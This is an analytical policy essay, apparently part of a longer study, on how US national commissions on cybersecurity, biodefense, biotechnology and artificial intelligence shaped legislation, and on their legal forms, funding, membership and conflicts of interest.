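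Some of the commission's technical advice still became policy. In May 2017, Trump signed an executive order that required every federal agency to manage its cyber risks with a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the commission had urged. The order also directed officials to study moving agencies onto shared networks and to work with industry against botnets, groups of hijacked devices that attackers use to flood websites with traffic. The commission's report had covered both subjects. But the commission's influence on the order is uncertain, because the framework dated from 2014 and civil servants who favored it were still in their jobs.

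The proposals for senior posts were less successful. The commission wanted the president to have a higher-ranking cybersecurity adviser, but in May 2018 John Bolton abolished even the existing lower-ranking coordinator's job. The commission also wanted an ambassador for cybersecurity, but in 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson moved to fold the department's cyber office into its economics bureau. The first cyber ambassador took office in 2022, under another president and after the Solarium Commission had asked for a similar post.

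Agency staff can maintain a technical standard when the president changes, but a senior adviser is useful only to a president who wants one. The adviser posts therefore needed someone in the new administration to argue for them, and the commission had little chance to find that person before its work ended.

A report may do better if it reaches candidates before an election, since a president-elect choosing a cabinet has usually already made the main promises. The Iraq Study Group published its plan in December 2006, as the 2008 presidential race was beginning, and Obama's campaign took it up. Obama was a first-term senator who needed to establish himself on national security, and a bipartisan report helped him. This is only one case, though, and Obama already opposed the war.

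### The crisis that produced no commission

The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than a million Americans, and by Tama's theory it should have been an ideal moment for a commission. By 2021, Wright notes, people were calling for one modeled on the 9/11 Commission. In March 2022, the Senate health committee approved a pandemic preparedness bill that would have created one, with only two members voting against it. Congress passed much of that bill in December 2022 as part of a large spending law, but negotiators left out the commission. In August 2023, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2023) was still urging Congress to create one.

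A private panel, the Covid Crisis Group, reported instead. Philip Zelikow, who had been the 9/11 Commission's executive director, led the group of 34 experts. It started work in 2021, with foundation money, to prepare for an official commission. When none appeared, it published its own findings in April 2023 as a book, *Lessons from the Covid War*. Like other private panels, it could not compel testimony.

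Research on other countries suggests why politicians may avoid a commission even after a disaster. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of British inquiries, starts from the observation that accountability and learning can seriously threaten the politicians in power. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* uses evidence from Chile to argue that governments appoint expert commissions to deflect blame, but hold back when giving experts authority seems riskier than keeping it.

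American presidents have had reason to worry about that risk. After the 1967 Detroit riots, Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission. In its report, the commission blamed white society for conditions in the ghettos and implied that Johnson's social programs were not working. Rhett Dawson, who ran the staff of two later commissions, told Tama that creating a commission was "like watching a hog learning to ice-skate."

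A COVID-19 inquiry would have been hard for anyone to control, because the response had involved two presidents from different parties, as well as governors and health officials across the country, and almost all of them had decisions to defend. After September 11, the victims' families pressed hard for an independent investigation, and Bush, who had first opposed it, gave in. Nobody applied comparable pressure over COVID-19 for long enough. This explanation is plausible but untested. The pandemic's length may have mattered as much, since Congress had spent trillions of dollars on the response before a commission could have started.

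### Waiting or reporting early

Someone who wants a commission on a danger that has not yet caused a disaster can push for it now or wait until a disaster happens. Waiting appears to offer much better odds, 56 percent against 31, but those figures cover only commissions that were created, and nobody created one after COVID-19. A commission that starts after a disaster also has to investigate while officials are already making decisions. It may finish after the main law has passed, as the financial crisis commission did, or hurry and recommend what its members already believed.

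An early commission has time to study the problem, but its sponsor should expect it mostly to make the issue visible and shape the agenda. *Acts of Commission*, an informal study written for foundations, describes this as one of two uses for national commissions; the other is moving an existing debate toward a decision. For its proposals to be useful later, an early commission should leave behind draft legislation and people who will keep the draft up to date and bring it to legislators when they are ready to act. Hart-Rudman's co-chairs were available to testify within weeks of the attacks, and the Kyl-Feinstein bill had already been through the Senate once.

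The drawback of keeping a proposal ready is that it may take a disaster to get it adopted. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was created only after September 11. A commission that works before a crisis should therefore also look for changes that an agency head can make without a new law or a public outcry, as the directors of the National Reconnaissance Office did. These changes will usually be smaller than the reforms that are possible after a crisis, but they can take effect before one.

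## Choosing the legal form: public and private commissions on biological threats

A commission that reports before a crisis may wait years for anyone to act on its advice, and its legal form partly determines whether it will still exist by then. Biological threats are a good subject for comparing the forms because Congress has created two commissions in this field since 2007, and private donors have funded a third since 2014.

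### The Graham-Talent Commission

Congress created the Graham-Talent Commission in 2007, in a law based on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, led it. In its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission said terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

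No terrorist group carried out a nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack by that date. One miss doesn't prove that the odds were wrong, but a commission can lose some credibility when it forecasts an event by a specific date and the date passes without it.

In 2009, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins wrote a bill based on the report, but it never became law. In January 2010, the commission issued a report card, giving the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and Congress an F for not reforming its oversight of homeland security. The next day, in his State of the Union address, President Obama announced an initiative to speed up responses to bioterrorism and disease, but the report card was too recent to have caused it.

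The commission's legal term ended soon afterwards. Graham and Talent continued its work through a non-profit, the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, which published another critical report in 2011. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the report in 2015 before funding a similar project, judged that it seemed not to have led to much policy change. Former staff of the newer project told the foundation that the center had concentrated on flaws in existing policy, while their project would offer advice and propose better policies.

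### A panel without a statute

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense began work in 2014 without a law or executive order authorizing it. Its co-chairs were former senator Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The panel justified its work by saying that nobody had comprehensively assessed the country's biodefense since the 9/11 and Graham-Talent commissions.

The Hudson Institute, a think tank, and a terrorism studies center run by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies sponsored the panel. Hudson also became its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing donations for it. The panel renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2019. In September 2025 it announced a move to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, with nine members, including Ridge and the former health secretary Donna Shalala as co-chairs (Bipartisan Commission on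 Biodefense, 2025). It was still holding public meetings in April 2026, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026).

The panel nearly ran out of money before it had written anything. By February 2015 it had held two of its four planned meetings and raised about $125,000, less than half of what it needed. It delayed the third meeting, and its staff told Open Philanthropy that they would have to pause without more funds. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner, then gave $300,000. The panel planned to spend $196,000 of its total budget of about $570,000 on fees for its prominent participants, nearly twice what it planned to spend on staff salaries. The fees were roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event.

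*A National Blueprint for Biodefense* came out in October 2015 with 33 recommendations, divided into 87 action items. According to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019), the launch generated 129,462,196 media impressions. Such counts cannot be that precise, and they don't show how many officials read the report.

The panel had concluded that the government could carry out everything within five years. When the time was up, it scored the results in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021):

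| Status | Action items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | 3% | Collect data on agencies' biodefense programs every year |
| Partial action | 56 | 64% | Produce a national strategy and a plan for implementing it |
| No action | 22 | 25% | Replace the BioWatch detectors |
| Emergency action during COVID-19 | 6 | 7% | Put the vice president in charge |

The biodefense commission scores progress on its recommendations more strictly than the Solarium Commission's successor does. The White House had issued a national biodefense strategy in 2018, which would have earned a Solarium recommendation the top score. The biodefense commission scored it as partial because the accompanying plan assigned no responsibilities and set no deadlines.

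Some of the other scores are generous. The commission wanted the vice president to have authority over biodefense budgets and scored this as an emergency action. "Not adopted" would be more accurate, because the commission's own account describes no president granting that authority.

The 3 percent completion rate can't be compared with the 31 percent average for agenda commissions, because the 3 percent figure covers every action item, large or small, and mostly measures implementation. The 2015 report did better on the adoption test than its own scorecard suggests, because Congress wrote one of the report's main proposals into law within 14 months.

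### The strategy Congress ordered

That proposal was the national biodefense strategy. The NDAA for fiscal year 2017, which became law on December 23, 2016, required the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services (HHS), Homeland Security and Agriculture to write one together. The Trump administration therefore had to give Congress a strategy whether or not anyone in the White House had read the panel's report, though Congress may have required it because of the panel.

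Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, which explains a larger grant in August 2016, argued that it was reasonable to believe the panel had influenced legislation. At the time, the House's defense bill and a separate Senate bill contained language on both a strategy and a White House coordinating council, as the panel had recommended. The foundation had a stake in that conclusion and relied on materials from the panel's staff.

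The wording of the act is better evidence. The panel had asked Congress to have GAO analyze gaps in resources "mapped against the requirements" of the strategy, and the act ordered GAO to do this in nearly the same words. The request was so specific that whoever drafted the provision had probably read the report.

The panel deserves credit for helping to make a biodefense strategy a legal requirement, but the idea was older. GAO had been calling for a more strategic approach since 2011. Asha George, the commission's executive director, gave Congress much of the credit in *Statement for the Record* (2023), calling the strategy a result of "Congressional direction."

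The White House released the strategy on September 18, 2018, along with a presidential memorandum on how to carry it out. The memorandum set up a steering committee of eight agency heads under the secretary of HHS, with a small team to coordinate the work. Each agency was to list its biodefense programs, the team was to look for gaps and overlaps, and the results were to guide the agencies' budget requests.

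GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined the strategy's first year. Officials at all eight agencies thought the process for finding gaps was at least somewhat well designed. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, which some officials said the government had never done before. But officials at four agencies were unsure how their information would be used to find gaps and set priorities. HHS had not written down a method for analyzing that information, or for counting the resources of states, cities and private companies, which own much of what the country would need in an outbreak.

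Nobody had clear power to move money or assign work. Officials at four of the eight agencies said the steering committee could not decide how agencies should spend their funds, and officials at four were reluctant to take resources from their core missions. Officials at only one agency thought the new bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities. HHS asked for $5 million to manage the strategy in fiscal year 2020, but Congress provided none of it. The milestones and the division of responsibilities were supposed to be ready for White House approval within 120 days, but the National Security Council (NSC) staff had not approved them after 16 months.

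The government had adopted the strategy but had barely begun to implement it. The commission did score the annual data collection as completed, but some officials considered the information it produced unreliable.

### Who should be in charge

The panel had anticipated the problem of authority. Its first recommendation in 2015 was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense, because one department cannot give orders to another and only someone close to the president can make them all cooperate. The Obama administration considered this but instead created a directorate for global health security and biodefense within the NSC. The Trump administration abolished the directorate in a reorganization, and the Biden administration restored it.

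GAO published its review on February 19, 2020. A week later, President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response to COVID-19. The panel had wanted something similar, a vice president who would direct the agencies' preparations in advance, but Pence's authority covered only one disease, and he received it after the virus had reached the United States.

The pandemic showed that the strategy had had little effect. The coordinating team's first annual assessment of the country's biodefense, due in June 2019, reached the White House in December 2020. By then, states had competed for protective equipment and testing supplies. The 2015 report had recommended that HHS set requirements for rapid tests that doctors could use at a patient's side, but the responsible office had not done so. This is perhaps the commission's best evidence that its advice would have helped, since the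 shortage of tests made it hard to track the early spread.

Its broader claims are less convincing. The commission wrote in 2021 that adopting its recommendations would have greatly helped officials in "preventing COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic." American reforms might have saved many lives in the United States, but they could hardly have been expected to stop a virus already spreading abroad. In the same report, the commission acknowledged that nobody would ever know what difference the full strategy would have made.

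COVID-19 helped some of the older proposals. Congress had twice asked the White House budget office for an analysis of biodefense spending across the government, in reports accompanying the spending laws for 2019 and 2020, but had received nothing by early 2021. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 made the analysis a permanent legal requirement, and the office released the first one in January 2023. Congress also gave one intelligence official the lead on biodefense, after the director of national intelligence had declined for years to appoint a manager for biological threats. The Biden administration issued a revised biodefense strategy in October 2022.

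The proposal to have the vice president lead biodefense made no such progress, and the commission gradually gave it up. In 2021 it conceded that the idea had appealed to neither Obama nor Trump and called the NSC the second-best choice. It suggested a deputy national security adviser for biodefense, supervised by the vice president. In its 2024 revision, *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, it recommended that Congress name the national security adviser as the leader of biodefense, with a deputy to do the daily work.

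That is a sensible retreat, since a president who doesn't want the vice president in charge can easily ignore a law requiring it. A post in statute, like the National Cyber Director's, would at least be harder to abolish than the directorate was. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was urging Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity.

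The 2024 edition has 36 recommendations and 185 action items, more than twice as many action items as the first edition. Some of the added items reflect what the commission learned from COVID-19, such as the need for cleaner indoor air. But a longer list makes priorities harder to see, and because the items changed, nobody can simply update the 2021 scores.

### BioWatch

The government did even less about BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run since 2003 to detect biological attacks. Laboratories must test the material the samplers collect, so even if the equipment works, a warning comes hours or days after an attack. In 2015 the panel asked Congress to pay for a better system and told DHS to replace the old detectors within five years or remove them from service.

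DHS began testing new technology at 12 sites in 2018 and hoped to deploy it fully by 2025. Some of the equipment came from the Defense Department and had already failed to meet the military's requirements. DHS also started testing before consulting the state and local responders who would have to act on the alarms. Changes of leadership then stalled the program, and in 2021 the commission found that no action had been taken on either of its BioWatch items.

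Congress meanwhile kept paying about $80 million a year for the existing network. The commission gave up on repairing it and in 2021 asked Congress to stop the funding until a proven replacement existed. It estimated that taxpayers would otherwise spend nearly $2 billion by 2025 on a system that had never met its original objectives.

Replacing BioWatch was harder than writing a strategy because it required technology that DHS did not have. Shutting the network down would have been technically easy but politically awkward. Its defenders could argue that it strengthened ties with local health departments and that its presence deterred attackers, a claim nobody can test. A member of Congress who voted to end it would also risk blame if an attack followed. The commission could criticize the program every year but could not make anyone defend the spending.

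### A statutory commission on biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. Its subject was broader than the biodefense commission's, covering industry and competition with China as well as biological threats. Its members included serving legislators, among them its chairman, Senator Todd Young of Indiana. The biodefense commission consisted of former officials, who had to persuade a member of Congress to introduce their proposals.

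The biotechnology commission's final report, in April 2025, called for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and a biotechnology coordination office in the White House. Legislators introduced a bill to create the office within days. The BIOSECURE Act became law that December as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. It restricts federal purchases from certain biotechnology companies linked to foreign adversaries, and federal contracts with firms that use those companies' products for government work.

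The commission had asked for such a restriction. But members of Congress had introduced versions of BIOSECURE more than a year before the final report, so its passage is weak evidence of the commission's influence. Still, the commission had an easier path than the biodefense panel because some of its members could draft amendments, vote on them and talk to the negotiators.

### What the donors may have influenced

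A private commission has to raise its own money, and the donors most willing to give may stand to gain from its advice. All of the biodefense panel's early funding came from the biodefense industry. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Sponsors / Donors* lists Emergent, SIGA, Bavarian Nordic, Elusys and PharmAthene, which have developed vaccines or drugs against anthrax or smallpox. Governments are the main buyers of such products. The page also lists the biotechnology industry's trade association, whose chief executive, the former congressman Jim Greenwood, was one of the panel's six members.

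One of the three items the commission scored as completed concerned the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. The commission wanted BARDA to regain control of its own contracts, and Congress restored that control in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The same law removed a White House budget review of certain purchases, which the commission had also requested. Both changes were likely to speed up contracts for companies like the commission's donors.

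This doesn't show that the donors bought the recommendations, because slow contracting can be a real problem in an emergency and a panel without industry money might well have proposed the same changes. But companies had their own reasons to lobby for those changes, so their adoption is weaker evidence of the panel's influence than the strategy is. Readers also can't know what else the panel might have proposed with different donors. It could, for example, have looked harder at the prices the government pays.

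Open Philanthropy's grants made the commission less dependent on industry but more dependent on Open Philanthropy. They grew from $300,000 in 2015 to a two-year, $5.2 million renewal in 2022. Including the $4.6 million in Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support 2024*, the grants total about $18.8 million. That is about six times the average cost of the official commissions in Tama's study, though those commissions did not have to pay for a decade of advocacy.

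The foundation sells nothing to the government, but it has its own priorities. In 2015 it said it probably cared more than the panel did about pandemics that could cause a global catastrophe, and less about weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. It made its 2016 grant without knowing which recommendations the panel would promote, which suggests it was not dictating them.

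The commission has since moved closer to the foundation's view. It now promotes a program to end pandemics within ten years, and its 2024 report thanks Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who investigated Open Philanthropy's 2020 grants. COVID-19 could easily explain the change, since it made everyone in the field think more about pandemics. Still, a commission that gets most of its money from one foundation would find it hard to publish something the foundation thought was a mistake.

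Publicly funded commissions can also be biased. Congressional leaders consider their own interests when they choose members, and companies can lobby them about those choices. But the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), where it applies, requires official panels to open their records, while private commissions can choose what to disclose. The biodefense commission publishes its donors' names, but it would be more useful if it also published the amounts they gave and marked the recommendations that would benefit a donor.

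### Which form to choose

The usual argument for a statute is that it gives a commission access to information. This matters most when officials have something to hide or when the evidence is classified. It mattered less for the biodefense panel, whose main findings concerned gaps that current and former officials were willing to describe in public. The panel also got around its lack of access when Congress ordered the GAO review it had requested. Even GAO could not interview the NSC's experts, so an official mandate would not necessarily have given the panel full access.

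Subpoena power is an even weaker reason to prefer a statute in most cases, because Congress has given it to so few commissions. Sponsors who expect to need it should make sure the bill includes it. For an inquiry into a disaster, it may be worth waiting for a statute that grants subpoena power, since a private panel such as the Covid Crisis Group has none.

An official commission also starts with an audience, because the law that creates it names who must receive its report. The biodefense panel was private, but its co-chairs still testified before the Senate homeland security committee, which Lieberman had once chaired, and George testified before a House committee in 2023. A private panel of less famous people would probably have had more trouble getting invited.

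Former colleagues can also help a private panel in ways that are hard to trace. Robert Kadlec, the panel's first director, left in 2015 for a senior job on the Senate intelligence committee's staff. In 2017 he became the HHS official responsible for preparedness, and his office later led the team coordinating the biodefense strategy. He knew the panel's proposals well, but he lacked the authority over other departments that the panel had said the job required.

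The main advantage of a private commission is that it can last longer. Graham-Talent officially ended about 14 months after its report. The biodefense commission was still operating five years after its own report, when COVID-19 made Congress more receptive, and it had a detailed list of what the government had not done. It could also choose new subjects and replace members without asking Congress.

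But a commission that can continue indefinitely has less reason to finish. It needs new reports to interest donors and the press, and by 2024 the biodefense commission had published 14. An official panel has a deadline, which forces its members to settle their disagreements and gives legislators a date to plan for.

Sponsors can combine the two forms by starting with a statutory commission and, before its term ends, raising private money for a successor. Graham and Talent's center changed little, which suggests that the successor also needs allies in office and specific proposals they can use. If Congress won't create a commission, a private one is a reasonable substitute for studying future risks, provided it can fund both the report and at least two years of follow-up. It should raise that money before recruiting members, preferably not from companies that would profit from its advice.

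## Choosing members and staff: the National Security Commission on AI

The biodefense panel's conflicts of interest came mostly from its donors. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was publicly funded, but several of its voting members worked for companies that sell computing and AI to the government. These members knew the technology better than most officials did, and their employers stood to gain from some of the commission's recommendations.

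Congress created the commission in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how the country could "advance the development of artificial intelligence" to meet its security needs. In an August 2018 summary, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the members also had to consider ethics, the risks of military use and the implications for international law. Congress wanted the commission to finish by October 2020 but later gave it another year, with the final report due in March 2021.

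### Fifteen members

The secretaries of defense and commerce appointed some members, and the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees appointed the rest. With fourteen people making appointments, nobody was responsible for the panel's overall balance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, lists the members and their jobs as of December 2019.

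| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Investors | Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners), Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which the CIA backs) |
| Former senior officials | Robert Work and Katharina McFarland (Defense Department), Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission) |
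| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |

None of the members was a serving legislator, whereas the Solarium Commission mixed legislators with officials and private experts. None worked for a privacy or civil liberties group either, although Clyburn, then a fellow at the Open Society Foundation, came close. When leaders of both parties make the appointments, they can balance a panel between Republicans and Democrats without balancing it between companies that sell a technology and people who worry about how the government will use it.

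Schmidt chaired the commission, and Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Both already had ties to Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and objects in military imagery. Work is credited with starting the project, and Schmidt was an adviser to Google's parent company when Google joined it and then left after employees objected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, until 2020. So he was advising the Defense Department in two roles for much of the commission's life.

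### The staff

Jassy and Catz were running large businesses at the time, so the staff must have done most of the drafting. NSCAI's *Final Report* names 44 staff members, including 29 who worked on research and analysis and two who handled relations with Congress. There were also 23 interns. Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, had been chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's second national security adviser. Three of the researchers were serving military officers. The outside contributors included Amy Zegart, who had counted the failed intelligence reforms of the 1990s, and Christopher Kirchhoff, who had co-written the memo on what makes commissions succeed.

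The staff was large enough to turn general ideas into detailed proposals. But its leaders, like the commission's mandate, came from the national security side of government, and this probably influenced which questions seemed most urgent.

### Advice in batches

The commission issued recommendations before its final report. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, the members argued that waiting another year would not serve the national interest. The president had just sent Congress his budget request, and committees were working on the next year's bills. An appendix supplied legislative text that the committees could use.

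Many of the proposals in this first batch were small. For example, the commission wanted the test for military recruits to cover computational thinking, and it wanted personnel officers to take a course on AI so they could recognize qualified applicants. But it also proposed doubling non-defense spending on AI research and creating a committee of senior defense and intelligence officials to push new technology through the bureaucracy.

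A second batch, of 35 recommendations, followed in July, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. A third came in October. The members unanimously approved the final report on March 1, 2021. It contained more than 100 recommendations, with draft bills and executive orders for many of them.

At a hearing that month, Representative Stephen Lynch joked that Congress usually assumes a 750-page document was written to avoid being read. He said this one was an exception because its draft legislation gave the committees a head start on their own work. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

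Publishing in batches commits members to advice before they have finished studying the subject. The commission said it would adjust its advice if it received new information, but it expected no major changes. Committing early seems a reasonable risk for small personnel reforms. It would be harder to defend for a proposal to ban or license something, where one late finding could change the recommendation.

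### What Congress adopted

Congress adopted many of the early proposals in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, but the counts differ. At the hearing, Representative James Langevin said a package based on the first set of proposals had produced 13 provisions, most of them about the workforce. Tara Rigler, the commission's spokesperson, told the AI newsletter The Batch that Congress had adopted 19 recommendations (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). Both counts may be right, since one provision can cover several recommendations and some of the 19 may have come from later sets.

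Neither figure gives an adoption rate. The 19 came from interim batches, so dividing them by the 100 or more recommendations in the final report would be wrong. Without a list of key proposals, nobody can compare the commission with Tama and Kirchhoff's averages.

Other claims about the commission's influence are less accurate. The Batch also credited it with recommendations in "over 190 laws" in 2021, when Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind. The commission had claimed only to have inspired "hundreds of bills," some of which had become law. Most bills never become law, so the count reflects legislators' interest rather than how many recommendations were adopted.

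The small workforce measures are the clearest successes. Rigler's examples included testing recruits for computational thinking and training human resources staff, which both closely match requests in the first batch. Congress probably would not have added computational thinking to a recruitment test in 2020 if nobody had asked for it.

The commission also deserves part of the credit for federal action on research computing, though researchers at Stanford had been campaigning for a similar national research cloud. The commission proposed a task force and then a pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the largest companies access to computing power and data. Congress ordered the task force in the same NDAA, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024.

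The commission's role in securing subsidies for chip factories is much less certain. It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to rebuild its capacity to make advanced chips. Congress authorized subsidies in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 and provided about $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. But chip manufacturers had also lobbied for the money, senators from both parties had written bills, and a global chip shortage had stopped car production lines.

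The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, gives Schmidt more of the credit. It argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that he and his proxies played a major role in shaping the law, which could benefit his investments. Because the group is trying to expose Schmidt's power, it has as much reason to exaggerate it as his admirers do. Even if the group is right, Schmidt had ways to influence policy besides the commission, which makes it hard to separate the commission's influence from its chairman's. In *Playing Both Sides*, a critique for EPIC, Winters (2022) cites a Politico report that Schmidt's philanthropic organization had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

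The commission wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which helped the armed services adopt AI, to report directly to the secretary of defense. Congress changed the center's reporting line in the NDAA for 2021, and Work called this "a strong first step." In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office had wider duties, which served the commission's general aim, but the commission had not proposed this structure.

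Rigler also credited the commission with a cyberspace bureau that the State Department set up in January 2021. The Solarium Commission had asked for something similar, so if both commissions count the bureau as a success, anyone who adds up their scores will count it twice. Government auditors found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with another body with a similar mission.

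Congress then made the Pentagon respond to the rest of the advice. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, required the secretary of defense to send the defense committees an annual report for two years on each recommendation about his department. He had to say whether he intended to implement it, and either give a timeline and the resources required or justify his refusal. He also had to brief the committees on how much money related programs were receiving.

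This is a good device for other commissions to copy, because it makes an agency reject a proposal openly instead of letting it lapse. Its main weakness was that it covered only the Pentagon, while roughly half of the recommendations fell outside the armed services committees' responsibilities. The law also did not require the Pentagon to publish its answers.

### What Congress left out

The larger proposals did much worse. The commission wanted a US Digital Service Academy, an accredited university where students would pay no tuition and then work for the government for five years. Lynch cosponsored a bill to create it, and several universities offered to help. Clyburn said at the hearing that she had heard doubts about the cost, the time it would take and whether the country needed another service academy.

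Representative Elise Stefanik also objected that the academy would take up to seven years to graduate its first class, while the commission said the country had to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Clyburn answered with quicker measures, such as a reserve corps of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Those measures probably suited the commission's deadline better than the academy, which Congress never created.

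The commission also failed to get a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. It asked for a technology council in October 2020 and again in its final report, this time under the vice president. Like the biodefense panel's plan for the vice president, the council depended on a president who wanted to run the White House that way. In March 2021, Work was still asking Congress to order the Pentagon to form even the committee of senior defense and intelligence officials, which the commission had proposed a year earlier.

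The biggest gap was in research funding. In March 2020 the commission called for $2 billion in non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2021, about twice the $973 million requested for the previous year. President Biden requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2022, according to Winters, which was still less than the commission had wanted for 2021.

By then the commission had greatly raised its target for federal spending on AI research. Schmidt told the hearing that it should reach as much as $40 billion a year within about five years, and Work put the Pentagon's share at $8 billion. Winters estimates that the government spent $6 billion on AI research and development in 2021, so reaching $40 billion would have required an almost sevenfold increase. The commission called that sum a "modest down payment" in its report, as quoted by VentureBeat.

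In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress authorized large increases in science funding, including about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, but it appropriated only about $9.1 billion for the agency that year. The armed services committees, which had created the commission and included its strongest supporters, could put a training course in the defense bill but had no power to appropriate billions for civilian research.

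Bajraktari seems to have expected this division. He told Defense Daily that the commission would use the six months or so left after its final report to promote the "low-hanging fruit." He hoped the White House and Congress would take ownership of the "big moves." None of the commission's members sat in Congress, so they could not introduce those proposals themselves.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

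The commission initially closed its meetings to the public. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, and its members heard more than 100 briefings in their first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Defense Department for records in February 2019. It asked the commission that September and sued both two weeks later.

The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's existing records, while FACA's rules on open meetings and records apply without a request. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and that FOIA therefore did not apply to it.

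Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in December 2019, because FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch," and Congress had used that language for the commission. The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. McFadden rejected that too in June 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because FOIA required it to disclose its past records and FACA required it to open its future meetings.

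But the judge dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because that law covers only bodies with substantial authority of their own, and the commission could only give advice. The parties settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The rulings changed how the commission worked. By its final report, it had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages in response to FOIA requests, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. In the report's preface, NSCAI names transparency as one of its two guiding principles and cites these figures as evidence, but it doesn't mention that a court had ordered it to open its meetings.

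Open meetings do not seem to have stopped the members from agreeing, since they approved the final report unanimously in a public session. But the commission wrote its first batch of recommendations, including those behind Langevin's 13 provisions, before the FACA ruling, so the public could not watch the members discuss some of their most successful advice.

Sponsors can avoid this kind of dispute by stating in the statute whether each law applies, as Congress did with FACA for the Graham-Talent Commission. For the AI commission, Congress left the question to a judge, who settled it about halfway through the commission's life.

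### Members with something to sell

The companies represented on the commission were competing for government business while their executives wrote its advice. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting in court over JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Work told the hearing that the Pentagon needed a secure cloud and should give priority to commercial AI products. Both may well have been good advice, but companies represented on the commission sold cloud services and AI products.

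Schmidt's interests were the most extensive. He was a leading investor in Rebellion Defense, a company founded in 2019 to sell AI to the military, and held stakes in several other technology firms. His financial disclosure was 38 pages long, far longer than the other members', according to Winters. The government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for a copy.

Some of his investments were in China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019 his family foundation put almost $17 million into a fund connected to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese firm that invests heavily in AI. The commission's final report later cited Hillhouse as an example of the competition the West faced.

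People reading the commission's warnings about China could not have known about the investment. That is a better objection than the theory that Schmidt gave the warnings to make money, which does not fit because tougher policies toward Chinese AI could have hurt the investment. The sum was also tiny beside his fortune, which Forbes put at $23.5 billion in 2021.

The group's other, more troubling finding is that in September 2019, an employee of Schmidt's private venture fund asked the commission's staff to help identify people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out." The emails don't show what the staff provided. Schmidt counted as a special government employee, and ethics rules bar such employees from using subordinates' official time for private purposes.

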